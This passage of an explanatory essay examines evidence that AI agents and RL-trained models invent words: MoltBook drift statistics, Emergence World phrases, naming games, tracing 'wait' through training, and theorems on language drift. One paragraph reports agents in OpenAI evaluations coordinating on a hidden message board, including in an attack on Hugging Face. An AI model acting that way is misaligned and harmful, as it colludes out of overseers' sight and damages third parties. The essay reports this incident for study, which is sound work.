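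$$d_t = 1 - \cos(v_t, v_{t+1}),$$

which is zero if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

They also measured how much each word's 25 nearest neighbours overlapped from one week to the next. Their third measure, lag-1 autocorrelation, is the correlation between a word's drift in one period and its drift in the next. They averaged it over the roughly 200 words that had drifted most in each community. Then they shuffled the order of the weeks many times to see how high the average would be if the order didn't matter.

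| Community | Drift | Overlap of neighbours | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoltBook (AI agents, by week) | 0.226 | 0.268 | 0.167 (not significant, p = 0.41) |
| Reddit (people, by week) | 0.120 | 0.384 | 0.313 (p < 0.001) |
| PTT (people, by month) | 0.111 | 0.332 | 0.622 (p < 0.001) |

Words on MoltBook drifted about twice as much as words in the human communities, and the amount of drift in one week did not reliably predict the amount in the next. Lin and colleagues attribute both findings to a difference in memory. People remember how others used a word, and each use constrains the next, but an agent's weights stay fixed, so activity on the network doesn't change the model, and it produces each post from the same training. Lin and colleagues conclude that a word can spread widely without the group settling on its meaning.

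Their main example is "crustafarian", a follower of a religion that agents founded on the network. More than 521 agents in over 80 sub-communities used the word. Its nearest neighbours in the early weeks included "crustafarianism", "lorb" and "tenets", and later they were "moltatholic", "scripture" and "taoism". Lin and colleagues describe this change as the word dissolving into general religious vocabulary.

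But a word's neighbours can change without its meaning changing. If agents first discussed the tenets of the new religion and then compared it with Taoism, "crustafarian" would get new neighbours but keep its meaning. "Catholic" would also get new neighbours if a forum on church doctrine turned to comparing world religions. To tell whether the meaning of "crustafarian" had changed, someone would have to read the posts and check whether agents applied it to different things. Lin and colleagues offer the word only as an illustration, along with a handful of others.

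The finding that MoltBook drifted more than Reddit is fairly robust, but the size of the gap depends on the method. Each of the eight Reddit forums drifted less than any of MoltBook's 20 sub-communities, so differences in topic don't explain the result. The older method showed nearly twice as much drift on MoltBook as on Reddit. A newer method, which represents each occurrence of a word separately, showed only about 15% more (0.093 versus 0.081).

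The autocorrelation result is much less reliable, because eight weeks of data give only seven week-to-week drifts for each word, and therefore at most six pairs of successive drifts to correlate. When Lin and colleagues cut the PTT series to MoltBook's length, its average autocorrelation fell from 0.622 to 0.039, and a longer Reddit series cut the same way fell to 0.021. Both are below MoltBook's 0.167, so Lin and colleagues rely mainly on the comparison with a single eight-week period on Reddit, where the human figure is clearly higher.

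Reddit was also a mature community by then, while MoltBook was brand new. To check whether age explains the difference, Lin and colleagues analysed the first eight weeks of r/vibecoding, a Reddit forum founded in February 2025. Its autocorrelation was 0.082, about half of MoltBook's but statistically significant. After 15 weeks it had risen to 0.220.

The correlation of 0.082 is significant and the one of 0.167 isn't, partly because two successive drifts share a week. If a word behaves unusually in week 3, its drift is high both from week 2 to week 3 and from week 3 to week 4, which produces a positive correlation whatever order the weeks are in. The test therefore compares the correlation in the real order with those in shuffled orders, and for r/vibecoding the real order gave a higher correlation.

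Even this could result from r/vibecoding's growth rather than from conventions. The forum grew from 25 documents in its first week to 644 in its sixth. Word2Vec gives noisier results with less text, so measured drift would tend to start high and fall as the forum grew, which alone could produce a significant effect of order. Lin and colleagues say that the growth inflates the forum's drift but doesn't affect the autocorrelation, though they accept that only a study lasting several years could rule out age as an explanation.

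The study also provides less evidence about invented words than its subject suggests. The drift figure is an average over thousands of words, nearly all ordinary, and the autocorrelation measures how much words move, not where. A coined word with a stable meaning could exist on MoltBook without affecting either number.

### "The ledger remembers"

Emergence, an AI company in New York, gives its agents far more memory than Lin and colleagues assume. Its platform, Emergence World, is a simulated town where agents live for weeks, hold jobs and vote on laws. In the second round of experiments, Emergence ran eight towns for sixteen days, with eighty agents in total. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) describes how an agent running on a model from the French company Mistral finished a piece of work and wrote "the ledger remembers". Other agents took up the phrase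 as a warning that everything is recorded and will affect your reputation. They used it more than five thousand times.

Baronchelli (2026), who has studied shared naming for twenty years, writes in the blog post *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* that nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for doing so. In that sense the phrase was spontaneous, but nearly everything it describes came from the agents' surroundings.

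*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform's first round, in which each agent's instructions gave it a role, such as scientist, engineer or conflict mediator. Each agent had three kinds of memory: an automatic, timestamped record of events, actions and conversations; a diary that it wrote and could reread; and a record of its relationship with every other agent, including a level of trust. Agents could also vote to punish one another. According to SmarterArticles, the second round added a central bank, a market for attention and a reputation system.

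So the town did keep a permanent record, and what an agent did could count against it later. "The ledger remembers" is an apt English metaphor for these facts, and English speakers have long used "ledger" for a record of debts, including moral ones. Even if the phrase is new, it expresses an existing concept and refers to something the platform's designers had built.

The memory systems also help explain the repetition. Once the phrase was in an agent's diary or its record of conversations, it could return to that agent's context repeatedly. If all the uses came from one town of ten agents, each agent wrote it about thirty times a day on average. At that rate it may have become little more than a way to sign off. Researchers can't tell from the count whether agents that used the phrase behaved differently. They would have to check, for instance, whether an agent became more likely to keep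 its promises after reading it.

Some other expressions from the towns are better evidence of a stable meaning. In the town with several companies' models, agents used "cold read" 1,472 times to mean a check by someone with no stake in the outcome. Claude agents wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", meaning that it had survived three independent reviews. If "cold hands" are the people who do cold reads, the agents extended the expression to a case it didn't originally cover, which is part of having a concept. The concept is still independent review, which human scientists already practise. "Clean null", OpenAI agents' term for a confirmed absence of a signal, is also close to ordinary scientific usage.

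Newspapers gave more attention to the messages that people couldn't follow. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) is a typical headline. According to SmarterArticles, human reviewers could not follow about 55% of messages from Gemini agents in the first days, around half from OpenAI's and over 40% from Claude's. The most famous phrase came from the Mistral agents, one of the most readable groups, and reviewers could follow most of their messages. An outsider reading a company's internal chat would also miss much of it, without suspecting a new language. Baronchelli notes that some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything.

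Emergence ran each town only once, so we don't know whether another run with the same models would produce the same phrases. As of late September 2026, it had not released the full transcripts. But the agents' profiles, the town's constitution and the configuration files are public, and searching them for "ledger" would be a quick first check on where the word came from.

In a much larger study, *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, Baronchelli and Henry Price (2026) tracked names through more than 2.5 million messages by 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 simpler grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names in every setting, but few became shared. Agents were more likely to adopt a name if they had been exposed to it, and adoption peaked near whoever had coined it. In the towns and on the network, shorter names did better.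 The names that spread across a town within hours were mostly for tools and proposals, which agents needed to refer to.

Five thousand repetitions of one phrase therefore look less impressive. If agents constantly produce names, a few will spread, and reporters will hear only about those. The link with exposure also suggests that agents picked up names from one another rather than each inventing the same name independently.

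Words do seem to have affected what agents did in one real incident, which METR and Redwood Research investigated in August 2026. As Baronchelli recounts it, agents running in OpenAI's evaluations found a shared message board and used it to coordinate, including in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents came to act on words such as "HOLD", "VETO", "owner" and "STOP", all used in roughly their ordinary English senses. The meaning of these words is much easier to test than that of "the ledger remembers", because an observer can check whether the other agents stopped.

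### Games with a right answer

Naming and signalling games have this kind of check built in. The experimenter decides in advance what counts as success, so nobody has to judge from a transcript whether two agents understood each other.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) sets out the rules of the basic naming game. Agents have to agree on a name for one object. In each round the experimenter picks two of them at random, a speaker and a hearer. The speaker says a name it knows, or invents one if it knows none. If the hearer already knows the name, both agents forget all their other names. If not, the hearer adds it to its list. Many names circulate at first, but the group eventually settles on one, although no agent ever sees the whole group. In the original paper, *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2006),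 Baronchelli and colleagues found that the shift to agreement becomes more sudden in larger groups.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes how Ashery and colleagues (2025) adapted the game to language models. They paired agents from a population of 24, and each agent chose one of ten names. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents choosing at random would match one time in ten and lose 35 points per round on average, so they had a strong reason to coordinate. Shared conventions emerged, and some names became the convention more often than others even when individual agents had started without a preference. A small group of agents that stuck to a different name could overturn an established convention.

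Critics objected that the models might just be repeating what they had read about naming games, a standard experiment. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the researchers deliberately used a well-known setting so that they could compare models with people and with theory. It adds that the group's bias was not present in its individual members. This is a fair defence of the study as research on groups, but the game still isn't good evidence of invention, because the experimenters supplied all ten names and rewarded the agents for agreeing.

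Later work raises a further doubt about where an agreed name comes from. Flint and colleagues (2026) had agents choose between two words and studied how group size affected the result. For the largest groups, they simulated agents using choice probabilities measured from real models. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity*, repeated runs stop producing different conventions above a certain group size, which ranged from two agents to around ten thousand depending on the model and the words. Above that threshold, the model and the pair of words therefore determine which word wins. The winner need not be the word that agents prefer on their own, because interaction can strengthen a preference, reverse it, or create one where individual agents are neutral. In Baronchelli's follow-up experiments, by contrast, agents introduced labels for objects with no distinguishing features, and separate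 groups with the same setup settled on different labels, so training alone can't have dictated the choice.

Even a genuine convention in a naming game has almost no meaning, because there is only one thing to name and the agents just have to say the same word. Signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969, require signals that distinguish between objects. A sender sees which of several objects is the target and sends a signal, and a receiver has to pick the target using only that signal.

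In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni had neural networks play games of this type. The networks had never been trained on human text, so no word in their signals could have come from pretraining. Today's language models are pretrained on human text, so experimenters can't rule out that source in the same way, but they can restrict the signals to meaningless letters.

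Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, did this with two copies of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. There were eight objects, which were red or blue, circles or squares, and small or large. In each of 200 rounds, both agents saw four of them, and the sender described the target with a short string such as "A B A". After the receiver's guess, both learned the right answer. Someone guessing blindly would be right 25% of the time. If $o_t$ is the target in round $t$ and $\hat{o}_t$ is the guess, accuracy over $n$ rounds is

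$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{o}_t = o_t],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise.

With 27 possible strings and a memory of only the last 20 rounds, the pair improved from 40% in the first 50 rounds to 66% in the last 50. With 25 strings and a private notebook for each agent, they reached about 87%. The prompt told them to develop consistent codes, with different codes for different objects, so the idea of having a code came from the prompt. But nobody told them which string to use for which object, and they couldn't have done so well if the strings meant nothing.

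Success does not reveal exactly what the strings mean, however. In the pair that reached 66%, on average three quarters of the objects shared their usual string with another object. The receiver often got by because only one of the candidates on display fitted. A quick calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose the eight objects form four pairs, and the two objects in each pair share a string. The target's partner is among the other three candidates with probability 3/7, and then the receiver has to guess between them. Everything else being perfect, accuracy would be

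$$\frac{4}{7} + \frac{3}{7}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{11}{14} \approx 79\%,$$

even though no string identifies a single object.

*Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) argues more generally that agents can learn to coordinate without interpreting their signals in the same way, and that most studies never check whether the interpretations match. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a new word should be stable, shared, and usable both from thing to word and from word to thing.

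Researchers could apply the same standard to words that agents coin without being asked. They could show an agent from Emergence's towns several reviews, some independent and some not, and ask it which were cold reads. A second agent from the towns would see the same reviews and, given only the expression "cold read", try to identify the ones the first agent picked. A third agent, which had never been in a town, should do the second agent's task as a control. If it did equally well, ordinary English would be enough to explain the expression.

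## Tracing a word through a model's training

Later versions of o3 wrote "watchers" more often than early ones, but outsiders can't tell from this whether RL introduced the word. OpenAI hasn't released the base model, which would show how often it already used the word, or the training data, which would show where the model could have learned it.

To find out when a model learned a word, researchers need training data they can search and checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) from before and after each stage. Only a few model families, including Olmo, Marin and Apertus, come with both. Most of the evidence about where models' words come from is therefore from fairly small open models, and it applies to commercial ones only by analogy.

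Open training also allows experiments, such as one Ettinger and colleagues ran while choosing a format for Olmo 3's midtraining data. They trained one version of a model on conversations with special markers around each speaker's turn, and another on the same conversations without the markers. The first version wrote the markers in its own answers. Its score on a set of school maths problems fell from 49% to zero, mostly because the grading program could no longer read the answers. Replacing the markers with ordinary text did little harm. So a short stretch of training late in the process can introduce a string into a base model's output.

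### Searching the training data

For the largest Olmo 2 model, *OLMoTrace* searches 3.2 billion training documents, which total 4.6 trillion tokens. It finds the longest stretches of a response that also occur word for word in the training data, keeps those least likely to match by chance, and displays up to ten matching documents for each. In one example, Olmo wrote a Tolkien-style story that included the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", and *OLMoTrace* found the phrase in fan fiction about hobbits.

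This works well for rare strings but badly for common ones. "Wait" must occur millions of times in any large collection of English text, so listing those occurrences can't show which of them led a model to interrupt its own calculations with the word.

OLMoTrace's highlights can also mislead. The software drops most short or ordinary matches, so a phrase without a highlight may still be in the training data. It also merges overlapping matches, and *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that the merged text may never occur as a whole. For example, if one document contains "the ledger remembers" and another contains "remembers every debt", the software could highlight "the ledger remembers every debt" even if no document contains that phrase. Anyone who wants to show that a model coined a phrase has to search the training data for the whole phrase.

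Exact search also fails when the model changes the names of things. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on code. Renaming the variables broke long matches into short pieces that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranked first. The search would fail in the same way if a model learned an idea from a document and gave it a new name.

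### Estimating which documents mattered

Even a perfect match may have had no effect on the output. Training-data attribution tries to measure the effect itself. The best-known methods, influence functions, estimate how a model's predictions would change if someone retrained it without a particular document. If $\theta$ stands for the weights after training on everything, and $\theta_{-i}$ for the weights after training on everything except document $i$, the influence of that document on a word $w$ following a text $x$ is

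$$I_i = \log p_{\theta}(w \mid x) - \log p_{\theta_{-i}}(w \mid x).$$

Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document, so the methods approximate this difference. *OLMoTrace* (2025) called these methods intractable for trillions of tokens. Newer approximations work on large language models, but *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a document can score highly because of something that merely occurs alongside the property of interest. For example, a document might score highly for "wait" because it contains a long algebra solution, even if the word itself made no difference.

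According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several studies have found that influence estimates correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers remove or reweight the data. Retraining the model is the obvious check, but it took about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also notes that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports their claim.

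RL makes a word harder to trace because the model learns from its own attempts at problems, which usually aren't in the released data. When a model starts using a common word frequently during RL, counting the word in the outputs of successive checkpoints is more informative than search or attribution.

### Where "wait" comes from

Reasoning models often write "Wait" before they recheck a step. DeepSeek reported that this word and similar ones became several times more frequent while it trained R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to RL. Many people took this as a sign that RL had taught the model to reconsider.

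In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted "wait" in solutions to competition maths problems by 120 released or final models and many intermediate checkpoints. All of these models can use the English verb, so a base model described as lacking "wait" is one that hardly ever writes the word in its solutions. The paper traces a usage in which "Wait" typically opens a sentence and interrupts the argument.

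| Model | Training | Accuracy before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL from a base model | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Mistral-Small-24B | RL from a base model | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner, Qwen3-4B | RL from a base model | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
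| Olmo 3 7B | Midtraining | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | RL from a base model | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

Eighteen of the RL runs started from base models that lacked the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote it four times in almost 2.4 million tokens, though part of that model's accuracy gain is an artefact, because its base model did badly with the prompt format. The models didn't switch to "hmm" or "hold on".

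Fine-tuning on reasoning traces had the opposite effect. Of 14 models fine-tuned on such traces from a base model that didn't use "wait", 13 began using it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The closest comparison is between Open-Reasoner-Zero and DeepSeek's distilled model, which both started from the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Only DeepSeek's model, which learned from traces, writes "wait" regularly.

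The fourteenth model, from Nvidia, opens sentences with "but" about 98 times and with "perhaps" about 28 times per 1,000 tokens, but writes "wait" only 0.2 times. Even that rate for "wait" would be above the 0.05 threshold that Kou and colleagues apply to the RL runs. The differences between these rates suggest that a model picks up whichever words appear most often in its example traces.

In Olmo 3, the change happened during midtraining. The model wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens at the end of pretraining and 4.03 times after midtraining. The midtraining data included nine sets of reasoning traces, which made up about 8% of the tokens. Other models, including Google's Gemini, OpenAI's o4-mini and Alibaba's QwQ, had written or rewritten much of this material. A 32-billion-parameter QwQ model writes "wait" 4.42 times per 1,000 tokens, so Olmo may have learned to use the word this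 often partly from QwQ. QwQ's own use of the word can't be traced further, because the data for its first round of fine-tuning are not public.

Kou and colleagues acknowledge that they can trace the word to a training stage but not to particular documents. Midtraining also added a lot of new maths and code, which may have contributed to the increase. A better test may already be possible, because Ettinger and colleagues trained one version of Olmo 3 on the full midtraining mix and another on a mix without reasoning traces or instructions. Counting "wait" in the output of both would show how much of the increase comes from the reasoning traces and instructions.

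A count of the word also includes uses where the model isn't reflecting on its work. A panel of annotators read small samples and judged that only 2 of 27 uses from the pretraining stage were reflection, compared with 15 of 27 after midtraining.

### The exception

Only one RL run, General-Reasoner, trained on Qwen3-4B-Base, picked up the word. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After RL, the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, mostly in real self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." The word also appeared when Kou and colleagues changed the sampling settings, so the result wasn't limited to one set of samples.

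They suspect that the habit was latent in the base model. Their own RL run from the same base gives this suspicion some support, since the rate rose from 0.02 to 0.08 in the first 200 steps before falling back to 0.03. A larger Qwen3 base trained with the same General-Reasoner recipe ended at 0.04, just below the threshold. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 describes a stage of pretraining with more science, code, reasoning and synthetic text, though it's unclear whether the data included reasoning traces.

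RL can reinforce a word that a model rarely uses at first. Suppose a model writes 100 million tokens of attempts during training. At one use in 434,190 tokens, "wait" would appear about 230 times even if its rate never changed, and some of those attempts would earn a reward. But a few early uses are not enough on their own. In Kou and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-Math, the base models also wrote "wait" very occasionally, and the word had disappeared by the end of RL.

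### What RL does to a word that is already there

Olmo 3's base model already wrote "wait" about five times per 1,000 tokens. When RL started from that model, the rate rose to 17.0 and then fell to 12.4 in the released model. The size of the rise depends heavily on how researchers sample the text. At a lower temperature, the final model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29% of its responses reached the length limit.

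The form of the word changed too. The share of uses with the standard form "Wait," with a capital and a comma, fell from 89% at the start to 37.5% at the end. Sentences beginning with the word shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1, and doubled forms like "Wait, wait" became more common. Kou and colleagues compare this to grammaticalization, in which ordinary words become grammatical ones and lose some of their form, as "going to" became a future marker in English.

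RL does not always make "wait" more frequent. Kou and colleagues did their own RL run from the same Olmo base for 400 steps, and the rate of "wait" ended at 0.81 times its starting value. In the released run, it had reached 1.58 times its starting value by the same point. RL also changed the rate in Olmo only slightly when it came after fine-tuning on traces.

They then added the word to a small Qwen model that lacked it by fine-tuning the model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,". This raised the word's rate to 7.52 per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of RL, the model wrote no "wait" in three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word disappeared just as completely from finished responses in a second run with a much higher length limit. This suggests that the length limit was not the only reason the word disappeared in the first run, where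 responses containing it were long and nearly half were cut off before they could earn a reward.

A word like "marinade" may be a superstition, which RL strengthens because it happened to appear in successful attempts. Kou and colleagues predicted that the planted "Wait," would spread, but it died out even though it appeared in plenty of successful attempts. Accidental habits may still take hold in other settings, but RL doesn't automatically preserve them.

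### Testing what "wait" signals

If RL makes a model write "wait" more often, the word might stop meaning anything, as "literally" has for many speakers. Kou and colleagues tested this by giving the model an error to notice:

1. They took the opening steps of a correct solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error in it.
2. They had the model continue both versions.
3. They recorded whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences.

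The hit rate $\mathrm{HR}$ is the share of continuations with the word after an error, and the false-alarm rate $\mathrm{FA}$ is the share with the word after correct steps. From these they calculated two quantities that psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals:

$$d' = z(\mathrm{HR}) - z(\mathrm{FA}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(\mathrm{HR}) + z(\mathrm{FA})].$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the word separates errors from correct steps, and is zero if the model writes the word equally often after both. The criterion, $c$, is higher when the model writes the word less often, whether after errors or correct steps.

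Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model writes "wait" after 69% of errors and 31% of correct steps. The two values of $z$ are about 0.5 and −0.5, so $d'$ is 1 and $c$ is 0. Another model writes it after 84% of errors and 50% of correct steps, so its values of $z$ are about 1 and 0. Its $d'$ is also 1, but its $c$ is −0.5. Both models distinguish errors from correct steps equally well, but the second writes "wait" more readily.

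In Olmo 3's base model, "wait" followed 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the correct steps. After RL, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. Sensitivity therefore rose from 0.77 to 1.29, while the criterion fell from 0.46 to 0.01. The model became more likely to write "wait" after both errors and correct steps, but the word also became a better sign of an error. Kou and colleagues report that this contradicted their prediction that the word would lose its connection with errors.

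This is much stronger evidence of meaning than a word count. The experimenters decide where the errors go, so they know when "wait" is appropriate without relying on the model's text, much as Wittgenstein's diarist could check his entries against a manometer. But the meaning found this way is close to the ordinary one, since people also say "wait" when they notice a mistake. The test covers only arithmetic errors, and a model can detect one without writing "wait". Testing a word like "shimmer" this way would require an event that researchers can switch on and off, and nobody knows what that event would be for most self-descriptive terms.

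The test also avoids relying on another model's judgement, which turned out to be risky. Kou and colleagues had a language model label which sentences in Olmo's solutions revised something. By its labels, the share of revisions fell from 26.0% to 12.9% over RL. Human annotators who read the same 60 sentences found a rise from 1.3% to 15.9%. A second model's labels were much closer to the human ones.

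### Three theorems about language drift

Kou and colleagues chose the word "wait" in advance. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ask more generally how far RL can move a model away from human language. They have in mind passages like o3's, but also milder oddities, such as Claude's "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which one online tool translates as "Only owners can merge".

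They define language drift as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. Let $P(z, y \mid x)$ be the probability that people respond to a prompt $x$ with the reasoning $z$ and the answer $y$, and let $\pi(z, y \mid x)$ be the model's probability of doing so. The drift is then

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y} P(z, y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z, y \mid x)}{\pi(z, y \mid x)}\right],$$

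where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over prompts that people write. Nobody can compute $P$, but proofs can treat it as fixed and unknown. Sullivan and Koller prove three things about RL that rewards only correct final answers:

1. RL allows unlimited drift. The reward ignores the reasoning, so a model can move as far as it likes from human reasoning without losing any reward.
2. Fine-tuning limits drift. If a model never gets worse at predicting its example texts, it must stay within some finite distance of human language.
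3. Any limit on drift also limits reward. Whatever the limit, a looser one would allow a model with a higher expected reward.

The limit for fine-tuning depends on the examples and can be large. A model fine-tuned on traces full of "marinade" would learn to write "marinade". The result for RL shows that drift is possible but not how likely it is. Sullivan and Koller say that RL permits drift but does not in itself cause it, and they cite evidence that RL tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

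The bigger problem is that the drift formula weights every text by how often people write it. A model therefore gets a high score for failing to produce things that people write, whatever it writes instead, so drift in this sense has little to do with strange vocabulary.

Suppose that people solve a certain problem in four ways, all equally common and all in plain English. A model that nearly always writes the first, and writes each of the others once in a million attempts, has a drift of

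$$\tfrac{1}{4}\ln\frac{0.25}{0.999997} + \tfrac{3}{4}\ln\frac{0.25}{0.000001} \approx 9.0.$$

A second model writes exactly as people do half the time and writes gibberish the other half. It is half as likely as people to produce any given human text, so its drift is only $\ln 2$, or about 0.7. By this measure, a model that always writes clear English can be much further from human language than this one.

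The proof that RL allows unlimited drift has the same feature. In it, the model moves step by step towards always writing a single piece of reasoning, followed by the most likely correct answer. Sullivan and Koller choose the reasoning people are least likely to write, but the proof would work equally well with the most ordinary reasoning.

The answers alone can satisfy the theorem on reward. A model with the highest possible reward always gives the best answer. People sometimes give other answers, so the formula assigns this model infinite drift even if its reasoning reads exactly like theirs. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this but still count it as language drift. They argue that if people usually get a problem wrong, human-like reasoning that led to the right answer would have to mean something different from what it normally means. This is plausible for very hard problems. But reward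 can also rise because a model stops miscopying results it has already worked out correctly, which doesn't require any word to change its meaning.

The theorem also doesn't give the size of the trade-off. A developer might be able to keep a model's reasoning perfectly readable with a negligible loss of accuracy, so the theorem doesn't show that useful RL has to produce unreadable reasoning, let alone new concepts.

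### Familiar and novel tasks

The experiments come closer to the question of new usage. Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They trained each model separately with RL and with fine-tuning on written solutions, and repeated each combination five times with different random choices, for 30 runs in all.

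They hypothesized that RL causes drift when a task is new to the model, because the model then has to discover new behaviour. The task was familiar to Qwen. The base model could already answer many of the problems, but it kept going and made up further questions. Since the score depended on its last answer, about two thirds of its improvement under RL could come from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma could solve almost none of the problems at first, and reached 23% and 12% under RL.

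Drift itself is impossible to measure, so Sullivan and Koller measured how well other models could follow the reasoning. They cut each trace off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. They showed each fragment, without the original question, to three instruction-trained models and asked what final answer it was heading towards. In a second version, they instead used other runs of the same base model with the same kind of training. The table gives the difference between RL and fine-tuning, summed over all the cut-off points. Negative numbers mean RL made the reasoning harder to follow.

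| Readers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three instruction-trained models | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Other runs with the same training | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

The pattern fits the hypothesis, and Sullivan and Koller found a similar one when they compared checkpoints of roughly equal accuracy. They conclude from the second row that separate runs drift in different directions, so a model may be unable to follow the reasoning of another trained on the same data.

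That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Fine-tuned runs all imitate the same written solutions, so they should be good at reading one another's traces. The RL runs had no common text to imitate, and their traces could differ only in how they lay out a calculation. The instruction-trained readers may also have seen many solutions in the style of GSM8K, which would make the fine-tuned models' traces easier for them to read. There was also only one task, so the comparison between familiar and novel is a comparison between Qwen and two other models, which differ in many other ways.

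The example traces contain no new words, but their style is stilted and repetitive, with sentence after sentence beginning "The number of". In one problem, John takes a newly adopted dog to the groomer, who charges $100 with a 30% discount. After RL, Llama wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100" and then reached the correct answer of $70. Sullivan and Koller read this as a change in what "the cost of the dog" refers to. It may also be loose phrasing that a person might use after a trip to the groomer. To tell which, researchers could check whether the same model uses "the cost of" this way across many problems.

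### What RL could originate

The two studies looked for different things, which may be why their conclusions seem to disagree. Kou and colleagues searched for "wait" and a list of similar expressions, and concluded that RL rarely coins a word, but their search would have missed any word not on the list. Sullivan and Koller measured whether readers could follow the reasoning, and concluded that RL creates new linguistic behaviour, but a model can become hard to follow without using unusual words.

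They also mostly studied different models. Of the 18 RL runs that started without "wait", 17 began from Qwen models, the family in which Sullivan and Koller found no drift from RL. If Sullivan and Koller are right that drift comes from novel tasks, Kou and colleagues may have studied the cases least likely to produce new language. The remaining run, on a Mistral model, went from 21.4% to 75.8% without picking up "wait", but one run is too little evidence to settle the question.

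There is much better evidence about what RL does to words a model already has. Depending on the training recipe, RL can make them more frequent, degrade their form, make them more reliable signs of an error, or eliminate them. A steep rise in "watchers" or "marinade" during RL is therefore weak evidence that RL introduced the word.

In a strict sense RL can't introduce any word, because it can reward only text the model has already produced. But it could produce a shorthand of the kind suggested for o3, by favouring more and more unusual uses of a word. That is the most plausible way for RL to give rise to a new sense, and neither study has shown it happening. With an open model, researchers could look for it directly by taking the sentences in which the final model uses a suspicious word and calculating the probability that each earlier checkpoint, back to the base model, assigns to the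 word at those points. If the probability is already high in the base model, the usage existed before RL began. If it starts very low and rises from checkpoint to checkpoint, RL has probably built the usage up, and researchers would then have to find out what the word means.

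## Tests that use only what the model writes

Tracing a word through training can show where it came from, but not what the model now uses it for. Most people who notice an odd word can't inspect the model's checkpoints or activations and can only send prompts and read the replies. They can still run four tests: varying the prompt, comparing definitions, having a fresh copy of the model apply the term, and replacing the term with nonsense. A dispute from 2022 shows why each test needs a control.

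### The hidden vocabulary of DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2 was an OpenAI program that made pictures from written descriptions. It spelled badly, so when a picture was supposed to include text, the text was usually gibberish. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) claimed that this gibberish came from a vocabulary the model had developed. They asked for "two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", copied the letters from the picture, and used them as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" produced bugs or pests about half the time. When they joined the last two phrases with "eating", some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs.

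Daras and Dimakis acknowledged that other strings gave random pictures, and that finding reliable ones took a lot of experimentation. Anyone who tries enough strings will find a few that seem to mean something, so the successes are hard to interpret without knowing how many strings failed.

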